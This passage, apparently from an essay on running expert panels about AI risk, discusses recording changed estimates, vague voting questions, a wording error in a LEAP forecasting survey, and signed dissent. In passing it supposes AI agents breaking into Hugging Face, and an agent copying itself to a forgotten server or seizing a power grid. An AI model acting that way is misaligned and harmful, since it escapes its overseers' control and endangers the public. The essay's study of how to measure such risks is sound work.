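Publishing the old and new answers together would show which researchers had changed their minds, and a sentence from each explaining why could be among the most informative parts of the report. If a well-known sceptic became worried after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, for instance, readers could see what had persuaded her. But a permanent record might make some people defend an old answer instead of correcting it. The panel could reduce this problem by asking everyone for a new estimate before reminding them of their last one.

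### Questions too vague for a vote

A panel could hardly hold a useful vote on whether loss of control is "sufficiently likely" to "merit attention", in Clare and colleagues' wording, because the result would not show why members voted no. One might think the chance is tiny, while another might think governments have more urgent problems.

The Clark Center had a similar problem with words for the size of an effect. Since September 2022 it has used only two, defined on its *US Economic Experts Panel* page. An effect is "substantial" if it is large enough to make a difference that matters, and "measurable" if its direction is clear but experts might disagree about whether it is substantial. These definitions help, but Acemoglu still had to explain that he took "use of AI" to mean the way companies design and deploy it today.

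Even professional forecasters make mistakes with wording. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI in schools because many participants had misunderstood it. They also asked what share of LEAP's experts would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", and first reported the average answer, 23%, as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone who is certain that progress will be rapid should still answer 50% if she expects half of the experts to deny it. The institute corrected the report after readers pointed out the mistake in a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*.

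The invented statement about 2040 isn't precise enough either. It would cover an AI agent that copied itself to a forgotten server and did nothing for a year, as well as one that took over a country's power grid. A panel could specify a minimum amount of damage, but then members who worry about a quiet loss of control would have to vote no. The panel would probably need several statements, and should test them on people outside the panel before members vote under their own names.

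Some disagreements can't be turned into statements for members to vote on. Ciarán Seoighe thought the tone of the 2024 report was too negative, and a vote on the tone would have shown only how many members shared his discomfort. A signed note works better for an objection like that.
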